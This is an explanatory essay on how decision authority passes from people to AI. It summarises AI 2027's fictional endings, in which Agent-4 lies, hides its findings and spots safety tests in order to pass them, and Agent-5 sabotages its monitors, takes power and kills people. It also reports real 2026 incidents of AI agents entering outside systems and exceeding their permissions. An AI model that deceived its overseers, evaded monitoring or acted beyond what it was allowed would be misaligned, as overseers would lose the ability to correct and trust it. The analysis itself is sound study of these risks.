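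In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims, and in November 2027 OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy over data centres, product development, lobbying and military work. By December, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps giving excellent advice and trading favours among officials. *AI 2027* describes this as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Kokotajlo later treated September as the point of no return, but in the story people keep some chance of control for about three more months, and two votes could still have stopped Agent-4 in October.

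People grant the AIs almost all power before the AIs seize the rest. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always give it. Generals overcome their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop because Agent-5 has convinced them that China is building terrifying weapons. The Chinese AI is making the same argument in Beijing. In 2029, the two AIs arrange a peace treaty and a joint successor, Consensus-1, which serves them rather than their countries. In early 2030, Consensus-1 still asks for and gets permission to build in areas where people live. A few months later, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

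AI 2027 argues that Agent-5 does not need to hypnotise anyone to get so many officials to go along with this. The plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it has useful things to offer and tells people something they already want to believe. This is fairly convincing for a committee that has already voted to continue, but less so for every major government over more than two years, during which nobody finds proof that the AIs are hostile.

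In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 have been using to communicate, so they have to message one another in English. Researchers ask isolated copies the same questions and get contradictory lies, which show that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries. The researchers shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research by only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then, but it reasons in English that people can read.

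People have taken their authority back, but they soon begin to give it away again. By February 2028, OpenBrain's chief executive runs most decisions past Safer-3, and the President chooses a China policy from three options Safer-3 has laid out. Safer-4, which arrives in April, is far more intelligent than any human. Tests suggest that it is aligned, but AI systems wrote most of them, and if the tests are wrong, people will find out too late. OpenBrain is therefore trusting an AI for the second time, and this time the trust is justified.

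In June, American and Chinese diplomats handle the formalities of a summit while their AIs steer the negotiations. In July, the two AIs agree on a treaty. Safer-4 reports all of its terms accurately to the White House, which accepts them. The Oversight Committee keeps its formal authority throughout, and Safer-4 obeys it, but no person worked out the treaty, the most important decision of the year.

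The slowdown ending also leaves enormous power with the committee's ten to twenty members, and an AI that obeys them could help them end democracy. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the same team's later work, sum up the two endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. This is slightly too definite, because *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee gives up its control. The team doesn't recommend either ending, and its 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree to go much more slowly.

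Consciousness plays no part in either ending. According to a footnote, whether the AIs are sentient doesn't matter for the story, and readers can imagine "behaves as if it understands" wherever the text says "understands". Other kinds of awareness do matter. Agent-4 passes safety tests because it can recognise them by being shorter and simpler than its daily work. It later works out how its own neural network operates and rewrites it in a far more efficient form, which becomes Agent-5. This is the closest the story comes to a machine waking up, but it is an engineering advance, and Agent-4 was already working against its makers.

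### How AI 2027 has held up

Detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of happening. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts this trade-off and says the authors wanted their scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

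In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked the group's own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. A plain average over the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors preferred to average over categories. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 49 months, until mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves their estimate to mid-2030.

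OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast in the scenario. The best score on a well-known programming benchmark was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. AI also sped up research less than expected. AI Futures Project later reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter, and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them.

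These grades provide very little evidence about authority, because they cover 2025 and nobody in the story defers to an AI about strategy until the middle of 2027. A real company's committee could vote the same way as the one in the story or differently, whether the company builds something like Agent-4 on schedule or ten years late.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence as AI replaces them in many separate roles, without a hostile AI, a decisive vote or a seizure of power. Economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because people can vote, complain and choose what to buy. They have also done so because they needed people to run them, and AI could remove that need.

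The argument starts with the economy. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies have to offer things people want. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, a smaller share of income goes to wages, and people's preferences have less effect on what the economy produces. Competition also pushes companies to drop human review, as in Dean Ball's argument. People may still become richer for a while because the economy is growing, even as their share of it shrinks. Later, companies run by AI might outbid them for land and energy.

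Culture similarly depends on people, because they have to take up ideas and pass them on. An idea that harms its believers too much tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have almost none. If AI systems write much of what people read, decide what to recommend and keep lonely people company, an idea could spread widely without benefiting the people who hold it.

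States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil, whose rulers can ignore their citizens. As an invented example, suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a tenth of its workers go on strike, it loses 6% of its revenue and has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI later does most of the work and taxes on wages provide only 5% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 0.5%. The workers still have the right to strike, but the government has little reason to negotiate. If machines also do the policing, there are no human officers who could refuse to break up a protest.

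The three changes reinforce one another because people normally use their influence over one system to correct another, so losing influence over one leaves them less able to correct the others. Workers who lose their jobs might vote for a tax on AI companies, for example, but the companies can outspend them on lobbying, and the government depends on the companies' profits. Much of the news that voters see about the tax may come from AI systems that the same companies run. Ministers who want to resist the companies also need AI to keep up with them.

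Steady improvement in AI is enough for all of these steps. None requires an intelligence explosion or a machine that is conscious or wants power. Real authority gradually shifts to AI systems, and to institutions that rely on them, while people keep their votes, shares and job titles.

The main objection is that aligned AI would prevent humans from losing influence. If AI systems do what people want, people can ask them to protect human interests, warn when humans are losing influence, and help people organise. Even if AI runs a company entirely, its shareholders still own it and can tell it to stop.

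Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions is not enough. An AI that faithfully serves a company or a ministry will pursue that company's profits or that ministry's goals. These institutions used to serve people partly because they needed people, and an obedient AI does not restore that need. Competition makes this worse because a company that spends money to protect human influence may lose customers to one that doesn't. They add that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

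This answer works against the idea that alignment solves the problem automatically, but less well against the more modest objection that good AI advisers might make it much easier for millions of people to see what was happening and agree on a response. States have overruled rich industries before. The outcome then depends largely on whether people reach that agreement while their votes and labour still give them influence.

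Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, accepts most of this argument but drops the assumption that institutions stop serving people. He imagines an AGI that acts in everyone's best interests. People let it decide what to eat, whom to date and how to vote because deciding for themselves would bring worse results. They gradually lose the skill of making decisions. He compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't manage their own affairs. Humanity would face a catch-22, because it would do worse if it stayed free than if it obeyed.

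Krook calls the loss of autonomy a harm that no reward can make up for. He compares the scenario to American slave-owners' claim that their slaves were happy, which shows that apparent happiness doesn't justify taking somebody's freedom. But unlike slaves, the people in Krook's scenario give up their choices willingly, at least at first. His case is strongest once they have forgotten how to decide, because they can no longer change their minds.

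### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) describes rapid acceleration with hardly any loss of human authority. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman expected AI systems to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do useful physical work in 2027. He calls AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and describes similar loops in which robots build more robots and data centres help build more data centres.

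Altman describes the change as gentle because people adapt at each step. He writes that exponential progress looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back, so each marvel soon becomes routine. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, even with vastly more intelligence available to them. He doesn't mention any machine becoming conscious.

On authority, the essay mostly lists things that should happen. Developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably pursues what people collectively want in the long run. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any one person, company or country control too much of it. Users should have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society sets. Altman does not explain how society would agree on those limits or enforce them against a company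 that disagreed.

Altman's event horizon metaphor also weakens his case, since nothing that crosses an event horizon can come back, however gentle the crossing feels. Life would also feel fairly normal from one year to the next in the scenario *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, so the smoothness Altman points to is no evidence that people are still in charge.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden break. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, but over decades and under human control. They don't think the idea of superintelligence is useful for predicting what AI will do.

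Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very quickly while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change how they work. When factories first got electric motors, many owners just replaced the steam engine and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous, because people there want proof that a system works before they rely on it.

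Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control because control is useful to whoever pays for the AI. A company that can't supervise its AI will suffer expensive errors, so it has a reason to use audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs. Over time, a growing share of human work would be controlling AI systems, much as machine operators replaced manual labourers in the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality and the concentration of power, but see these as problems for ordinary politics to manage.

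Events since then have supported some of these claims and cast doubt on the rest. AI took over most of Anthropic's coding in under a year and a half, far faster than factories adopted electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that an AI company can adopt AI more easily than any other organization, and that hospitals and courts have changed much less. Their argument about control is harder to defend. If most work becomes supervision, people keep their authority only if the supervisors do more than approve everything. Businesses have a reason to prevent errors that cost them money, but much less reason to prevent harm to everyone else.

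### Losing control and losing understanding

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes the conditions for loss of control rather than telling a single story. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. This would require AI that can evade control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The experts disagree widely about how likely this is. When they published the report in February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were getting better at some of them, such as working for long periods without help.

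Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They acted outside their permissions, but the incident does not meet the report's definition because people could still shut them down.

The 2025 edition of the report distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems hide what they are doing or resist being shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, either because the systems are too fast or complicated to follow or because people trust them too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The race ending of *AI 2027* combines the two. Agent-5 sabotages its monitors, and officials have largely stopped questioning its advice.

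The 2026 edition treats situational awareness as a practical problem because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. None of its claims depend on machines having experiences.

In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL describe three worrying trends in how well people and machines understand each other, according to a summary in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. AI is increasingly able to design and improve other AI, in ways so complex that people may be unable to tell why a system makes a particular decision. Groups of AI systems may communicate in forms increasingly unlike human language. AI can also infer people's fears and insecurities from their online behaviour, so machines may come to understand people better while people understand machines less.

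Horvitz and West see this growing ignorance, rather than the growth of AI's power itself, as the greatest danger. Such ignorance would undermine the overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has to judge roughly how well her delegate's aims match hers. If she can't judge that, she can't tell whether she is delegating sensibly or has lost control. Two of the trends also appear in *AI 2027*, where Agent-3 reasons in a form that people can't read and Agent-4 reasons in one that even Agent-3 can't follow.

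### The accounts compared

| Account | What accelerates | Who decides | How authority passes | Does machine awareness matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | AI research, then the robot economy | Officials in name, Agent-5 in practice | People grant most of it, and AI seizes the rest | Consciousness doesn't; recognising tests does |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | The same, after a pause | A small committee in name, Safer-4 for many major decisions | People take it back, then grant much of it again | Consciousness doesn't; Agent-4's recognition of tests does |
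| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Replacement of people, at any steady pace | People, with less and less effect | It drifts | No |
| Krook | AI's ability to make good choices | A benevolent AGI | People grant it, then lose the skill to take it back | No |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | AI research and robot production | Users, within limits that society sets | People are supposed to keep it | No |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | AI methods, but not adoption | People, increasingly as supervisors | People keep it | No |
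| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI abilities, with no runaway needed | Nobody who can regain control, in the worst case | AI evades control | Consciousness doesn't; recognising tests does |
| Horvitz and West | AI design, faster than human understanding | People who understand less and less | It drifts | No |

These accounts, including the most pessimistic, describe the change in detail without assuming that machines will become conscious, in the sense of having experiences. That doesn't show that machines never will. Where awareness matters in these accounts, it means that a model can recognise a test or work out how its own network operates.

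The speed of AI progress is also a poor guide to who ends up in charge. Altman expects very fast progress and assumes that people will keep control, while Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose it even if progress is steady. The two endings of *AI 2027* start from the same intelligence explosion and differ because two committee members vote differently. An explosion would still make control harder to keep, since people would have less time to notice mistakes and more reason to rely on machines that outperform them.

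Among these scenarios, an AI openly seizes power only in the race ending, after people have already given it access to the army, the factories and the government. In most of the scenarios where people lose authority, they first hand over decisions because the results are good. The AI may be hostile, like Agent-5, or kind, like Krook's guardian, and for a long time the people approving its decisions could not easily tell which.

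## How much decision authority do AI systems hold now?

By late 2026, AI systems were making an enormous number of small decisions that nobody checked, many of them about software. As far as anyone can tell, people still made most of the decisions that would be hard to undo, though sometimes only by approving what an AI had proposed. Nobody has measured AI decision-making as a whole. The most detailed figures come from AI companies, which can see how customers use their products. These figures mostly record whether a person approved an action, which is a measure of formal authority. Measuring real authority also requires knowing whether the person would have caught a mistake.

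### How much freedom people give coding agents

A coding agent writes and runs software on its user's computer, so a mistake can delete files as well as mislead someone. The best data on how much freedom users give these agents are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions. At the time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%.

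Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in, rather than giving up oversight. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

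The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Anthropic also studied 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude classified the actions and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. But customers may have checked the finished work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

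Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presented evidence that approving each step had never given users much control. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate isn't alarming by itself. But in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

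On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made that automated check the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans. This moved the default from level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer waits for a person's approval, to something like level 7. Users can switch back, and if the check blocks the agent three times in a row, the agent returns to asking them for approval.

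Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more done. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same experiment, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, these limitations don't easily account for a catch rate of 13.6%. Users gave up some formal authority in August, but they seem to have had little real authority over individual commands before that. They kept more authority over the direction of the work, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

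### When output doubles, who reviews it?

Programmers usually submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

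The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people reviewed more than twice as many as before, even though the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so there were roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes.

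A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written ones were no less likely than others to get a human review. So reviewers do not seem to have decided that AI code needed less checking. They had too much code of every kind to review, like the overseer in the delegation model who has ten delegates instead of one. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through with only automated approval.

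It isn't clear that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show how easy the code will be to maintain. The study also covers a single company that was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so some of the doubling in output may have had other causes. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

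Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of it.

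*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset got no review. Other AI agents reviewed most of the rest. When people took part, they were often telling an agent what to do next rather than judging the change themselves. Counting reviews under human names can therefore overstate how much human judgement went into the code.

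### Companies beyond software

Outside programming, the evidence is mostly surveys. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents (roughly, rolling them out beyond trials), up from 27% the year before. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

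IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports on a survey that drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Of those respondents, 36% worked for the larger organisations, so the 40% figure is based on about 620 people describing their own employers, and some of them may not have known exactly what their company was doing. Use within each company was also limited. No more than 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in any one part of the business that IDM lists. The share was highest in IT and lowest in manufacturing, at 3%.

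A survey like this measures how widely companies use agents, regardless of what companies let those agents decide. A bank whose agent drafts replies to customers and one whose agent refuses loans would both count as scaling agents. The rise from 27% to 40% shows that large companies have more opportunities to hand over decisions than a year earlier, but not how many decisions they have handed over.

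### Letting a chatbot decide about your life

People also bring personal decisions to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included Anthropic researchers and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, replace users' moral judgements with Claude's, or lead users to act against their own values. Claude rated the conversations to protect users' privacy. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

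Anthropic reports that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

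In the typical case involving actions, someone asks Claude what to say to a partner or a date, sends the message word for word, and comes back for the next one. Some users later regretted sending these messages, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They were free to write their own, but while they relied on Claude this way, it was deciding what they said to people they cared about.

These rates mostly measure risk rather than harm, because one conversation seldom reveals what a person values. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. They also point out that deferring to someone isn't always a loss. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, may get what she wants.

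If people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a figure the researchers use for illustration, even the rarest severe problem, at 1 in 6,000 conversations, would occur about 17,000 times a day. Users also rated the riskier conversations more favorably than average. AI companies use such ratings to train their models, so a model that learned to please people could learn to take over more of their choices.

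### How often do people follow wrong advice?

People may follow an AI's advice because it is good, so researchers test for blind trust by making the AI wrong on purpose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in three experiments. Most could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

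The puzzles were the kind in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports. These rates overstate how passive the participants were, because some would have got the puzzle wrong without any help. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those with access to one were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after mistakes.

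PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the third experiment, half of the 450 participants got a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and learned immediately whether they were right. With the bonus and feedback, the share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Few jobs provide such quick feedback. A manager who hires the wrong applicant on a computer's recommendation may find out a year later, and never learns how good the other applicants would have been.

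Training may make people more careful about relying on AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified targets in a hypothetical military task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were better than the public at judging how far to trust the algorithm. The researchers think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it.

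In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion of tumour was above or below a threshold. In 29 others, the AI led them to correct a mistake. Because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments, the pathologists must have followed wrong advice more than 7% of the times they received it.

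That 7% isn't directly comparable with the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's experiment, because the studies used different tasks and counted different cases. Part of the gap is probably due to when people could see the AI's advice. The pathologists, like the cadets, committed to an answer before they saw any, while Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before they had thought about the puzzle. An organisation that wants its staff to keep real authority could therefore ask them to record their own judgement first. This would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, and the extra effort may affect how people use the AI. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

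Rejecting a computer's good advice can also be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. People continue to hand decisions to machines partly because keeping a person in charge does not guarantee a better decision.

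### What the law reserves for people

Several laws and agreements reserve certain decisions for humans. The oldest important one is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The usual example is a bank's automated refusal of a mortgage. The right does not apply if a contract requires the automated decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human review and contest the decision.

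A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities have said this isn't enough, and that the employee must have the competence and authority to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at what determined the outcome, even though the lender's staff had formal authority over the loan.

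Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the article explicitly mentions automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products such as medical devices, which have their own safety rules.

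In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. How much a rule like this protects workers depends on what the human decision-maker does. If software gives a manager 40 names and she signs all the dismissals in ten minutes, she has spent 15 seconds on each person and has probably learned nothing that the software didn't tell her. She could still truthfully tell a court that she made the decision.

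In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't a treaty and provides no way to check that either country complies. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president could still order a nuclear strike because an AI system misread radar data.

Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the United States has used an AI system called Maven extensively in its war against Iran. Targeting information now reaches senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Before 2026, one American unit using the system needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. Commanders still decide whether to attack, but far fewer people examine the evidence first, and the number of targets leaves less time for each.

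Rules that require a human decision therefore protect formal authority but may do little to protect real authority. Anthropic's testers had full power to refuse the dangerous command, but about 86% approved it. The rules are still useful because a named person has to answer for the decision, someone who loses a job or a loan has a person to appeal to, and an organisation that keeps the right to decide can start using it again. But a regulator who wanted to protect real authority would have to check how people use their powers, for example by planting errors to see whether they catch them.

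### Authority that nobody gave

These figures all concern decisions that people delegated or failed to keep control of. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also took actions that nobody had authorised, including entering other organisations' computer systems.

When people give an AI system authority, they choose the system, can set limits and can take the authority back. A system that takes authority has control without any right to it, and keeps that control only until someone stops it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agents briefly had some real authority but no formal authority. Approval rates and surveys of companies can't detect this, because there was no approval to record.

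Still, an agent that people allow to work for hours with broad access has more opportunity to exceed its permissions than one that has to ask before each step. But the incidents are weak evidence of a lasting transfer of decision authority, since people found out what the agents had done and stopped them.

### Decisions that people took back

The best evidence that people still make the larger decisions is that they reversed some of them in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped some tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

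OpenAI went further in late September after another incident, saying it would pause all other training and most other work with its most capable models when they could use tools. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

The August pause has clearly ended. OpenAI said it would end the September pause only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and by early October there had been no public report of a restart.

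The companies made these decisions even though doing so cost money and gave competitors time to catch up. This is evidence against any claim that AI development had already passed out of human hands. It is weaker evidence that people outside the companies had control, because a handful of executives made the choice for reasons that outsiders could only partly check, and no law obliged them to.

Postponing a new model is also easier than withdrawing one that people already depend on. The software company that He and colleagues studied would be a harder test. AI wrote hardly any of its pull requests at the beginning of 2025, but about 90% by April 2026. Many of the same developers still worked there, so they could probably go back to writing the code themselves, at perhaps half to two-thirds of their current output. They would also have to maintain a large amount of code that no person had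 reviewed.

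## Should people hand decisions to AI on purpose?

The executives who paused their training runs in 2026 could still stop their own machines. In November, people in and around the AI industry began to argue publicly about whether anyone should deliberately give up that kind of power. They used the word "handoverism" for the view that people will, or should, entrust the direction of the future to AI. Combining "will" and "should" causes some of the confusion, because someone can expect a handover and dread it. The main advocates would give power only to a future AI that people had good reason to trust, so the argument is mostly about whether people could ever have such a reason and whether refusing would be any safer.

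### Alexander's versions of a handover

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defends the idea of handover in *Against Against Handover*, an Astral Codex Ten post that several critics later answered. He separates two views that he thinks critics lump together. Successionists want AIs to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if the AIs kill people or ignore their interests. Alexander considers this very bad. Handoverists want people to put their own interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. He finds this plausible, but warns that the whole topic is speculative.

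He starts from a liberal view of the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people, cities would let them do it. He sees no reason to treat legislators differently, and suspects that those who do are thinking like nationalists, who want one of their own in charge.

Alexander then describes five possible handovers, from weakest to strongest. In the first, which he calls "Kemalist AI", AI soldiers are aligned with democracy itself, so that they would refuse to help anyone overthrow it. He argues that would-be tyrants fail today partly because workers and soldiers would turn against them, and AI may replace both. Whoever commands the military AIs could then seize power. Even if the president needed the consent of the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they could all seize power together.

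The name presumably refers to Turkey's army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. That precedent is not very reassuring, because the same army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI army loyal to democracy would have to judge when democracy was in danger, and it could be wrong.

In the second version, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. Alexander imagines a perfectly aligned Claude 10 that cannot lie, wants only to serve, knows when to ask for advice and agrees with you more than any human candidate does. He asks whether you would still vote for one of the humans. In the third, "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI representative, perhaps by filling in a questionnaire or naming a favourite pundit. The representative votes as the citizen would if they had better information and thousands of hours to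 negotiate, and the citizen can always override it. In the fifth, "God", people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then tell it to arrange the world as it thinks best.

| Version | What the AI decides | How people could take the decision back |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Whether an order threatens democracy | With difficulty, since the AI has the weapons |
| President Claude | Whatever a president decides | By voting it out, if it then leaves |
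| Parliament of Angels | How to vote for each citizen | By overriding one's own representative |
| God | Everything | Only if the AI agrees |

Alexander orders his versions by how much they hand over, but ranking them by how easily people could reverse them would change the order. Kemalist AI, the first on his list, may be harder to undo than the parliament, even though AIs do far more of the governing in the parliament. He partly acknowledges this when he says relying on AI soldiers would be more final than relying on human ones.

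### From an essay to a public row

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already attacked the idea in the Harvard lecture that OpenAI published. He uses "silent consensus" to mean the expectation that humans will lose their primacy in the world, which he thinks people mostly whisper or leave unsaid. He conceded that this might turn out very well for people if the machines cared about them.

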